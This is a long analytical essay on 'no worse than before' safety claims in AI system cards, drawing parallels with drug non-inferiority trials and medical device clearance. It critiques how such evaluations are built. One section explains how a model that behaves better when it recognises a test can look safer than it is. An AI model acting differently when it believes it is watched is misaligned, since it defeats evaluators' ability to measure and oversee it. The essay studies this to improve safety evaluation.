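OpenAI expects results to vary more when the attacker has more attempts, and it called its findings, including a decline from GPT-5.3 Instant, "directional rather than definitive". That description is fair, but it applies equally to OpenAI's August report, where it repeated the caveat and said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna performed comparably to recent predecessors.

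### When the test changes between system cards

An outsider who relies on a published score assumes that the test has not changed since. OpenAI warned in August that policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time, so scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

The reported unsafe rate for the same model can change a lot from one card to the next. On nonviolent illicit requests, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 Instant gave that model an unsafe rate of 14.7%. For a similarly named category, the March 2026 card for GPT-5.3 Instant lists GPT-5.1 Instant at 34.4%, and the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists it at 9.3%. The categories may not match exactly, and OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so both the test and the model may have changed. A new model that an outsider measured at 20% would look safer than GPT-5.1 Instant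 by the March figure but less safe by the other two.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle 5,000 health conversations, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a change in the model from those of a change in the test setup. OpenAI updated the way it runs the test between March and May. Over the same period, the average length of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers fell from 2,140 characters to 1,724, while GPT-5.2 Instant's hardly changed. The new setup alone would probably have affected both models, so GPT-5.3 Instant may have changed as well.

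When a test changes, OpenAI reruns its older models on the new version and prints the scores side by side, a practice also described in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex. This makes the comparison within each card much sounder, but it doesn't help outsiders who want to compare their own score for the new model with an old score for the reference model.

### Unequal conditions

A drug trial is unfair if the comparator's dose is too low. A comparison of AI models can be similarly unfair if the models get different amounts of elicitation, the effort put into drawing out what a model can do. Giving the old model better tools, more computing time or more carefully written prompts will favour a developer's claim that its new model is no more capable of helping with an attack. If both models get too little elicitation, the weaker one may look as capable as the stronger.

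OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August models at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use it, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense. But OpenAI's finding that Sol is comparable to its predecessor on disallowed content, except for gore and sexual content, applies only to the lowest setting, and paying ChatGPT users can choose how much effort Sol puts into an answer.

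OpenAI found that longer answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, and in May it began to correct for this. The correction reduced GPT-5.2 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.6 points to 1.0, so most of the apparent difference in quality came from GPT-5.2 Instant writing longer answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score better than it behaves in ordinary use. If both models recognise tests equally often, the measured gap between them shrinks. If the new model recognises them more often, it can score better than the old one even when it is less safe. Suppose Heron 1 gives unsafe answers to 4% of difficult requests in ordinary use and Heron 2 to 6%, and that neither gives any when it recognises a test. If Heron 1 recognises a fifth of the test prompts and Heron 2 recognises half, their measured rates are 3.2% and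 3.0%. Heron 2 then looks slightly safer, although it gives unsafe answers 50% more often in ordinary use.

Neither more prompts nor a better grader will fix this, because the answers in the test really are harmless. Some researchers have begun to build countermeasures into their tools, but the scoring tool that Gautam and colleagues published in 2026 has none. They leave open whether the problem matters for the fairly small models they tested.

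### Prompts chosen from the old model's failures

Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. A developer builds a test from the prompts the old model failed, so the old model scores 0%. The new model fails only about 10% of these prompts and scores about 90%. A new model that was twice as unsafe, failing on 20% of all prompts, would still score about 80%.

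Drug trials have the same problem. The FDA warns that a trial favours the new drug if many of the patients have already failed to respond to the old one. The result may still be useful to people the old drug didn't help, but it doesn't show that the new drug is better for everyone.

The size of the effect depends on how many failures the two models share. In the earlier example with 300 prompts, the new model failed 10 of the 12 prompts that the old model failed, so it would pass only 2 (17%) on a test made from those 12.

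OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", so the choice of cases could put the reference model at a disadvantage. The older models clearly don't fail every case, since they score well above zero. A response can be less than ideal without being unsafe, and the cases seem to come from several models. OpenAI was already using the benchmarks in August 2025, so some of the cases may predate both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and those cases wouldn't particularly favour either. The models that supplied the cases are at a disadvantage against later models, which could exaggerate the progress made since then. OpenAI doesn't publish which model each case came from, so outsiders can't estimate by how much.

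One of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors, so it consists of old failures by design. Another uses ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts. GPT-5.6 Luna made roughly 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on both. This suggests that the choice of old failures did not produce most of the improvement, because Luna should then have gained much more on the flagged conversations than on the ordinary ones.

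This kind of selection favours the new model, so it can't explain a result in which the new model does worse.

### The GPT-5.3 Instant card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, published in early March 2026, reported several such results. The table converts the scores into unsafe rates and adds the figures from May, when OpenAI reran the same models.

| Category | GPT-5.1, March | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.3, March | GPT-5.2, May | GPT-5.3, May |
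|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 34.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Self-harm | 12.6% | 7.7% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| Biology | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.4% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Hate (merged with harassment in May) | 4.1% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
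| Graphic violence ("gore" in May) | 11.1% | 14.8% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 13.3% |

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant was worse than both older models on sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. The self-harm decline also appeared in simulated long conversations, where the share of acceptable messages fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to additional safeguards in ChatGPT.

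In March, OpenAI described the declines on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour as having "low statistical significance", so readers might have taken both for noise. In May, the decline on graphic violence had become a 10-point improvement, but the one on violent illicit behaviour was almost as large as before. OpenAI says "gore" is only a new name for its old violence category, so the test should be the same. An outsider in March had no way to tell which decline would persist.

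The improvement on nonviolent illicit behaviour reversed too. GPT-5.3 Instant was almost 9 points better than GPT-5.2 Instant in March, but 2 points worse in May. This happened because GPT-5.2's rate, the reference score, fell from 16.8% to 5.3%, while GPT-5.3's barely moved.

OpenAI also wrote that in the remaining categories the model was "either on par or improves upon previous launches". That claim covers hate, where GPT-5.2 Instant had an unsafe rate of 13.2%, against 4.1% for GPT-5.1 Instant. The difference may not have been statistically significant, but OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a test result.

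OpenAI stated that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant, but it doesn't explain which results it averaged or how it weighted them. In an unweighted average of the eight categories, GPT-5.3 has the highest unsafe rate, at 9.5%, against 9.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.4% for GPT-5.2. Adding the three tests with simulated conversations gives the order OpenAI described, with 7.9% for GPT-5.3, 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's eight-category average also depends heavily on its 34.4% unsafe rate for nonviolent illicit behaviour. Without that category, the averages are 5.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.8% for GPT-5.3.

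In the health results, a small drop in the average hid larger drops on individual criteria. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 95.3% on HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench that uses criteria doctors agreed on, which was half a point below GPT-5.2 Instant. It fell by 10.1 points on one criterion and by 5.5 on accuracy when a patient's local circumstances might matter, but gained 4.4 on asking for missing information and 4.0 on expressing uncertainty where nobody can be sure. If a criterion makes up a twentieth of the total, a 10-point drop on it lowers the average by only half a point, even if nothing else improves.

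The meaning of the 10-point fall is also unclear, because the two versions of the card describe it differently. The PDF version describes it as poorer behaviour in emergency triage, especially in deciding when to ask for more context before referring someone to care. OpenAI's web version mentions only "poorer behavior in seeking context before referral", which would worry a doctor much less.

OpenAI deserves credit for including two older models, naming the declines, and listing every change of more than 2 points in the health criteria, including the bad ones. Without those details, outsiders could not have noticed most of the problems described here.

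### When the offline and online tests disagree

GPT-5.3 Instant's performance on self-harm declined in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed or simulated conversations. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate the disparity, and it made the same promise in May for GPT-5.5 Instant and in August for Sol.

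The online result is reassuring only if the test could have detected an increase. OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations it reviewed or how it identified the bad responses. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a request about self-harm as difficult as those in the offline test. If the unsafe rate on such requests rose from 7.7% to 10.5%, as it did offline, a million conversations with each model would contain about 77 unsafe responses from the old model and 105 from the new one. Even if reviewers found every unsafe response, a test of that size would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. A test with 100,000 conversations per model would almost certainly miss the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for a much larger test, so OpenAI may well have run one large enough.

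Before it released GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In offline tests, the new main model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and in early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This agreement shows that OpenAI's online tests can detect a large change in a common fault, but it is weak evidence that they can detect a small change in a rare one. Sycophancy is probably much more common than dangerous advice about self-harm, and the change in sycophancy was far larger.

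The offline test could also be misleading if its prompts exaggerate a weakness that real users rarely encounter. Someone with access to both models could run the same difficult conversations through each test and see which one misses the failures.

### A model that the test must flag

Drug researchers can check assay sensitivity directly by adding a positive control, a group that should produce a known result. The FDA says that a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. If the trial fails to detect the side effect in the group taking that other drug, its finding about the new drug means little.

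For an AI test, the positive control is a model known to be less safe. Gautam and colleagues used their altered copies, which no longer tended to refuse. No safety benchmark existed for Norwegian public services, so they had no answer key for checking each grade. They checked instead whether the scores fell for the altered models, depended mainly on the model under test, and stayed stable when they repeated the test.

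The study used versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters and eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. One language model asked the questions in each scenario, and another graded the conversation from 0 for the worst failure to 4 for a safe result. The study ran every combination ten times. When the largest local model, with 122 billion parameters, was both questioner and grader, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model outscored a randomly chosen run of its altered copy in 98% to 100% of pairs. With the other combinations judged reliable, it did so in at least 89% of pairs.

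The model under test accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores, the questioner for 28% and the grader for 25%. Each figure leaves out the variation that the other two explain, so they needn't add up to 100%. A single run of an ordinary model typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9.

The choice of grader and questioner mattered a lot. The smallest grader gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had graded as severe. By the formula above, such a grader would hide nearly half of any difference in severe failures. The two larger local graders missed about 10% of these failures, and GPT-5's new grades differed from its earlier ones in 4% of such cases.

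When GPT-5 asked the questions, it drove even the ordinary models to low scores, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. A questioner this strong is useful for finding a model's worst behaviour, but comparing two models requires one that both can sometimes withstand.

A score can also fail these checks. Gautam and colleagues applied them to Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that rates models on 38 dimensions. The rating for generally "concerning" behaviour passed, but some others failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or rarely registered anything. The researchers have not yet tried the checks on deliberately bad scoring tools, which would be a harder test of the method.

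Their positive control doesn't show that the test can detect small differences. A model that has largely stopped refusing is far less safe than the original, so a test can detect that change and still miss a worsening of one or two percentage points. A tester can make a subtler control by mixing the answers of the two versions. In the earlier example, Heron 1 gave unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests, and a copy without safety training gave them to 85%. Replacing a randomly chosen one in 40 of Heron 1's answers with the copy's answer to the same request raises the unsafe rate by 2 points. If that mixture passes a test with a 1-point margin, the test can't support the claim that Heron 2 is no worse.

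Developers often have the models they need for a positive control. Anthropic, for example, already tests versions of its models without safeguards. Outsiders who can't run the reference model can still use altered open models to check their own prompts and graders. But these controls won't reveal whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, because a copy that can no longer refuse gives unsafe answers whether or not it recognises the test.

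## How the same claim fared with medicines

Sanofi-Aventis sold the antibiotic telithromycin as Ketek. The FDA approved it in April 2004 for pneumonia caught outside hospital, bacterial sinusitis, and sudden worsening of chronic bronchitis. The FDA based the approval on non-inferiority trials against other antibiotics.

Sinusitis and bronchitis often clear up without treatment, so it was unclear how much the other antibiotics helped, and therefore whether the trials could distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one (assay sensitivity).

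As a hypothetical example, suppose 75% of patients recover from sinusitis without treatment and 80% recover with the comparator. A pill with no active ingredient would be only 5 points worse than the comparator. In a trial with a 10-point margin and about 1,100 patients in each group, that pill would have an 80% chance of passing. Running the trial carefully wouldn't prevent this, because the margin is twice the comparator's entire effect.

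Ketek's harms became clearer after it went on sale. In the controlled trials, 0.07% of patients on Ketek developed hepatitis, and all recovered. FDA's *Safety Synopsis for December 14-15, 2006 Ketek Advisory Committee* (2006) counts 12 reports of acute liver failure linked to the drug by April 2006, after about 5.2 million prescriptions. Four of those patients died and another needed a liver transplant. The reporting rate was 23 per 10 million prescriptions, three to four times the rate for the antibiotics moxifloxacin and gatifloxacin. If that were the true frequency, a trial would have needed about 1.3 million patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

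The FDA's staff warned that report rates aren't true frequencies, since doctors report more in some periods than in others and the drugs had been on sale for different lengths of time. But the staff could at least compare the drugs, because the FDA collects reports about all of them in one system.

In December 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 2 that Ketek's risks outweighed its benefits for sinusitis, and 17 to 2 again for bronchitis. They voted 16 to 3 to keep it for pneumonia. According to Pink Sheet (2006), a trade publication, most members agreed that they would have changed their minds about the two milder illnesses if trials had shown Ketek to be better than the drugs it was compared with.

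The FDA removed both uses in February 2007. MDedge's *FDA Scraps Two Ketek Indications* quotes John Jenkins, who ran the agency's Office of New Drugs, calling the conditions "generally nonserious and often self-limited illnesses". According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)*, the agency also added a boxed warning against giving Ketek to people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. By October 2006, its staff had counted 15 cases in which Ketek made that disease worse, against 7 for eight comparison antibiotics combined.

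None of this showed that Ketek was worse than its comparators at curing sinusitis. The "no worse" claim may have been true, but it gave too little evidence of a benefit to weigh against a rare and serious harm. Besides the trial design, irregularities in the trials and the use of foreign safety data had made the approval controversial.

An AI developer would be in a similar position if it claimed that a new model's safeguards were no worse than the previous model's, but nobody had shown that the earlier safeguards prevented much harm.

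### The audit of 2010

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the FDA used these trials. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new kinds of drugs submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2009. Ketek's application was submitted too early to be included. The FDA couldn't readily say which applications contained non-inferiority trials, so GAO staff identified them from the agency's reviews and asked the FDA to confirm the list.

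Of the 43 drug applications that included non-inferiority trials, the FDA approved 18 based on those trials and 11 based on other evidence, such as a trial against placebo, and it turned down 14. The trials' margins were mostly between 5% and 20%, most often 10%.

GAO found no evidence of creep in the 18 approvals, but it was looking for the extreme case in which drugs end up no better than a placebo, and it didn't assess whether the FDA had been right to accept the margins. Some of the comparators had themselves been approved through comparison with another drug. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the same comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior. In one case, the FDA's reviewers noted that a drug they were approving would be unsuitable as a comparator in future.

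In draft guidance from 2010, the FDA recommended that a company with several possible comparators choose the most effective one. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a new model with the safest earlier model. System cards often compare it with its immediate predecessor, which may not be the safest.

Unlike readers of system cards, the FDA could also reanalyse the companies' data. It rejected the margin for a trial of Exjade, a drug that removes excess iron from the blood, and for one of two trials of the HIV drug Reyataz. It approved both drugs because its own analyses showed that they would have beaten a placebo. It also approved the antifungal drug Noxafil, although the company hadn't adequately justified a margin of 15%, because one trial showed that Noxafil was superior to its comparator and the other showed that it was at most 3% less effective. Somebody who knew only that these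 drugs had "passed" or "failed" couldn't have reached those conclusions.

Nine other applications contained non-inferiority trials that the FDA considered poorly designed, for instance because the company had chosen an unsuitable comparator or miscalculated the margin. The FDA had told the companies of its concerns an average of about 30 months before they applied. It accepted none of these trials as main evidence, though it approved seven of the nine drugs for other reasons.

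Twelve of the 18 approved drugs had at least one main trial that used a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. Experts told GAO that combining a surrogate with a non-inferiority design makes a drug's true effect more uncertain. Most comparisons in system cards also combine the two, using scores on test prompts as a surrogate for harm in the world.

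### Vioxx and the missing placebo

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the opposite problem, because it did worse than the drug it was compared with and Merck attributed the difference to that other drug. In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial mainly tested whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, which it was. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

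Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. This was plausible, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. The difficulty is that a comparison of two drugs measures only a ratio:

observed ratio = (effect of rofecoxib on risk) / (effect of naproxen on risk)

Each drug's effect is the heart attack risk with the drug divided by the risk with no drug, so 1 means no effect. The ratio of the two effects would be 4 if rofecoxib quadrupled the risk and naproxen did nothing (4 / 1). It would also be 4 if rofecoxib did nothing and naproxen prevented three quarters of heart attacks (1 / 0.25), or if rofecoxib doubled the risk and naproxen halved it (2 / 0.5). Enrolling more patients would have made the estimate of the ratio more precise, but it would not have shown which of these explanations was right.

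Evidence from outside the trial weakened Merck's explanation but did not rule it out. Aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third of heart attacks, so naproxen would have had to be far more protective than aspirin to explain the whole difference in heart attacks. But the trial recorded few heart attacks, so its confidence interval was wide enough to include a reduction with naproxen as small as 30%, close to aspirin's effect.

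A trial against placebo could separate the two explanations. Merck ran one, called APPROVe, to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon from returning. About 2,600 people took part, and those given rofecoxib took half the VIGOR dose. The rofecoxib group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and the placebo group had 26. The rate was about 1.9 times as high with rofecoxib. A placebo doesn't protect the heart, so Merck couldn't attribute the excess to the comparator. It withdrew the drug in September 2004.

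APPROVe did not rule out a protective effect from naproxen. Dividing VIGOR's ratio of 4 by APPROVe's 1.9 gives only weak evidence of one, because the two trials differed in dose, patients and the events they counted.

AI comparisons have the same ambiguity. If Heron 2 gives more harmful answers than Heron 1, its developer can say that Heron 1 was unusually cautious. If the two score the same, a critic can say that Heron 1 was unusually bad. Testing a third model whose behaviour outsiders already know would help settle either argument.

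### The diabetes margins

The closest precedent for a safety margin fixed in advance comes from drugs for type 2 diabetes. Companies had developed these drugs mainly to lower blood sugar, expecting this to improve patients' health. FDA (2018), a background paper for the agency's advisers, lists findings that cast doubt on this expectation. In trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 0.67% in the control groups. An analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone suggested that it raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under intensive blood sugar control and 203 under standard control.

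In July 2008 the FDA asked its advisers how large an increase in risk a company should have to rule out. Most thought the limit for the upper end of the risk ratio's confidence interval should be between 1.2 and 1.4. In December the FDA issued guidance with two limits. Before a company could market a drug, the upper end had to be below 1.8, "with a reassuring point estimate". If it wasn't also below 1.3, the company might have to run a further trial after approval. These limits applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, including those that had shown no sign of added risk.

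The strictness of such a limit depends on the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the trial. For two groups of equal size and a drug that truly has no effect on the heart, the number needed is roughly:

E = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln H)²

H is the limit on the risk ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. For an accepted error of 2.5% and a 90% chance of passing, z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 1.28. The last column of the table gives the largest observed increase at which a trial of that size could still pass.

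| Limit on the risk ratio | Events needed | Largest observed increase that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 26% |
| 1.4 | 372 | 14% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 11% |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 7% |

The limit of 1.8 is therefore weak by itself, since a drug could pass even if patients taking it had 26% more events than those on placebo. This may be why the FDA also asked for a reassuring point estimate. In SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide designed to meet the 1.8 limit before approval, the company planned for at least 122 events, the number in the first row.

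Companies needed enough cardiovascular events, not just enough patients, so they enrolled people who were likely to have them. Earlier trials had often done the reverse. The main trials for liraglutide's original application excluded patients with significant heart disease, and only 3% to 13% of patients in the main saxagliptin trials had a history of coronary artery disease. In SAVOR-TIMI, the later trial of saxagliptin, nearly 80% of the 16,492 participants had established cardiovascular disease. AI developers do something similar when they test models on difficult prompts.

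By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None showed excess cardiovascular risk, and some showed a reduction. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, these reductions led the FDA to also approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. A company that only wanted to show "no worse" had good reason to run a large and careful trial, because the same trial could show that its drug was better.

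The main measure covered only heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Saxagliptin met the safety standard on that measure, but more patients went to hospital with heart failure on saxagliptin than on placebo. The FDA's advisers stressed in 2018 that cardiovascular safety data should not be limited to events caused by clogged arteries.

The FDA then dropped the fixed limits. In *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the 2008 guidance, the agency explained that none of the trials had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow. Its advisers had also wanted any trials after approval to depend on warning signs in a drug's development, "rather than a one-size-fits-all approach". The draft instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in late-stage trials, 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 treated for two years.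 At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, 600 should be over 65, and 500 should have chronic kidney disease. If a drug raises a particular concern, the FDA may still ask for data with enough events to rule out a stated risk. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in May 2026.

These numbers provide less assurance than the old limits did. If 2% of patients had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a control group would produce about 160 events. That is enough to test against the 1.8 limit but only about a quarter of the number needed for the 1.3 limit.

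Whether the FDA was right to relax the rule depends on how far eight good results apply to the next drug. They are good evidence about drugs that work in the same way, but much weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. In 2018 the agency asked its advisers whether results for some members of a drug class should count for the others. An AI developer makes a similar inference when it uses one model's results for another from the same family.

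The most useful features of the 2008 rule for AI are that the regulator, rather than the company, set the margin and that the margin was the same for everyone. The reference was also easier to obtain than an old AI model. Companies compared their drugs with a placebo, both on top of usual care, so no competitor could withhold the placebo. Usual care varied because doctors could add other diabetes drugs, but anyone repeating the trial could provide it.

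### Getting hold of the reference drug

Under a 1984 US law, a company can sell a generic copy of an approved drug without repeating the large clinical trials. It has to show that its copy contains the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, and that the body absorbs it in the same way. To test absorption, it needs samples of the brand-name drug, which a competitor makes.

A generic company can usually buy samples of the brand-name drug from a wholesaler. But some brand-name companies tightly controlled distribution of their drugs and refused to sell to would-be competitors, sometimes citing FDA safety programmes that restrict who may handle a risky drug. Without samples, the generic company couldn't compare its copy with the original, so it couldn't apply for approval, however good the copy was.

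Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. It allows a generic developer to sue a company that won't sell it, on commercially reasonable terms, enough of the drug for testing. If the developer wins, the court orders the sale and awards legal costs, and it can add a financial penalty large enough to make delay unprofitable. For drugs under a restricted safety programme, the developer first needs the FDA's authorisation to obtain them. The law gives developers a way to get samples for testing but doesn't require the brand-name company to reveal how it makes the drug.

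Outsiders who want to compare a new AI model with an old one have no such right. The comparison with generics is imperfect, because a generic company needs another company's product to prove a claim about its own. An AI developer usually has both models, and it is outsiders who need access to check its claim.

The law also covers reference drugs that have left the market. In November 2016, the FDA published a notice about a discontinued 180 mg tablet of CALAN SR, Pfizer's version of the blood pressure drug verapamil. Heritage Pharma Labs had petitioned the agency to determine why the tablet was no longer sold. The FDA checked its records, the medical literature and reports of side effects, and found nothing to suggest that the tablet had been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. It therefore kept the tablet on its list of discontinued products, and other companies could continue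 to use it as the reference for their copies. If the FDA had found a safety problem, it would have removed the tablet from the list, and no company could have won approval for a new copy by reference to it.

A similar check would be useful for AI. A claim to be no worse than a retired model is much less reassuring if the developer retired that model because it was dangerous. Developers give reasons for retiring models, but no authority checks those reasons.

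A drug can still be the legal reference when no tablets of it are available for testing. In that case, the FDA can name another approved version, often an existing generic, as the standard for laboratory comparison. New copies are then compared with an earlier copy, so small differences could add up from one copy to the next. This risk is limited because a copy fails the test if it is absorbed either too well or too poorly.

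### Europe's draft guideline

The European Medicines Agency is rewriting its rules on "no worse" claims. Its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, from October 2025, would replace a 2000 document on switching between types of trial and a 2005 document on choosing the margin. The public could comment until May 31, 2026. In August 2026, the agency's web page listed the guideline as "Draft: consultation closed", so the text could still change.

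The draft deals at length with trials in which the comparator doesn't perform as expected. A company should plan in advance how it will check for this and report the result. If the trial has no placebo group, the company has to compare its comparator group with those in earlier trials, looking at how well patients responded, who they were, how much data is missing and how often doctors departed from the protocol. If the comparator performed differently, the margin chosen beforehand may no longer be appropriate. If the company expects differences from the earlier trials when planning the new one, it should choose a stricter margin to compensate.

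An AI developer that reruns its older models, as OpenAI does, could follow the same rule by publishing each old score beside the new one and explaining any difference.

Missing results also get more attention in drug trials than in system cards. Some statistical methods fill the gaps in both groups from the same distribution, which makes the groups look more alike. If a tenth of the answers from each of two AI models are missing because of technical faults, and the tester fills all the gaps with the same average rate of harmful answers, the measured difference between the models shrinks by a tenth. The European agency says companies should typically not use such methods in the main analysis of a non-inferiority comparison, because the methods can understate the difference when the new drug is actually worse.

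Under the draft, passing the test doesn't guarantee approval. The regulator still weighs all the benefits and risks, along with any weaknesses in how the company planned and ran the trial.

### Where the parallel with drugs breaks down

The naproxen sold in pharmacies today is the same molecule that Merck used in the VIGOR trial, so a researcher who doubts an old result can buy some and run a new trial. A developer can change an AI model without changing its name, and once the developer withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer get it. A drug's effect can also differ from what earlier trials found, but not because the drug itself has changed.

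Outsiders can also find out which drug trials exist. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage in a public database, and to post the results of many of them. Companies don't always comply, but a researcher can often see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it. By contrast, an AI developer can run a comparison twenty times with different prompts and publish only the most flattering version, without outsiders knowing that the others exist.

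Drug companies also have to convince a regulator that can see their data and refuse approval. The FDA depended on that access and authority to make its corrections for Exjade and Reyataz and to set limits for diabetes drugs.

Other differences make the AI developer's task easier. Volunteers in VIGOR and APPROVe had heart attacks before anyone knew that rofecoxib was dangerous, but a developer can test a model's answers to harmful requests in isolation, without hurting anyone. The developer can also give both models the same prompts, whereas patients usually get only one of the treatments. Adding a third model takes computing time rather than years of recruitment. A question like Merck's about naproxen, which took about four years to settle, might take an AI developer an afternoon.

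## How the same claim fared with medical devices and software

Most medical devices reach American patients through a claim about how they compare with an existing device. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a new device and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device, often without a new trial in patients.

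FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains how the agency compares a new device with a predicate, the earlier device used as the reference. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The test has no general numerical margin. The predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the present system, or one later cleared by comparison with another device.

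For many of the devices on sale in 1976, manufacturers had never had to prove safety. A chain of comparisons can therefore lead back to a device whose risk nobody has established.

Congress meant the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval, which requires a company to show that its own device is safe and effective. But it let older types of high-risk device use 510(k) until the FDA decided how to regulate each type, which took decades. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of studies from the US and Europe, cites a GAO finding that the FDA reviewed 342 high-risk devices under 510(k) between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228 of them.

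### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

One such device was DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used the agency's files to trace the implant's predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades.

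The ASR XL combined a porous surface that bone could grow into, metal-on-metal contact and a very large ball, 57 to 63 millimetres across. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some of the predicates for the large ball were for partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage instead of a metal cup. The metal-on-metal design traced back to three hips from before 1976, which had long since gone out of use because patients so often needed another operation.

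The Metasul, a metal-on-metal hip, did have good clinical evidence. But its ball was no more than 32 millimetres across, and its cup had a layer of plastic behind the metal surface, so its record was of little use for judging the ASR XL.

In September 2008, two months after the FDA's decision, the Australian joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat operations at a high rate. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat operations within five years at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

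A trial could have found a difference this large with few patients. If 13% of people with the new hip and 3% with other hips needed another operation within five years, about 110 patients per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would have delayed the product by years, but without it the difference could be discovered only after the hip was on sale. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) quotes Rita Redberg, the study's senior author, saying that high-risk devices should undergo randomised trials. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

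AI developers also split a claim between several reference models. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview on capability and with Opus 4.7 on behaviour. Its argument is better than DePuy's because Opus 4.8's overall capability lay between those of the two reference models and Opus 4.7 was already in general use. But each comparison covers only capability or only behaviour. If a model's risk depends on how the two combine, someone still has to assess them together.

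### Predicates with a recall of their own

Long ancestries are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Half of them cited only one predicate, but a typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. In 128 cases, the ancestry couldn't be traced further because the public summary was missing or didn't name the predicate.

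*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses "predicate creep" to mean the change that builds up when the FDA repeatedly clears devices that differ slightly from their predicates in technology or use. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) adds that these chains of predicates make it hard to reconstruct why the FDA considered a given device equivalent.

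A company may even choose a predicate that its maker has recalled. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found that it was adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so they don't disqualify a predicate.

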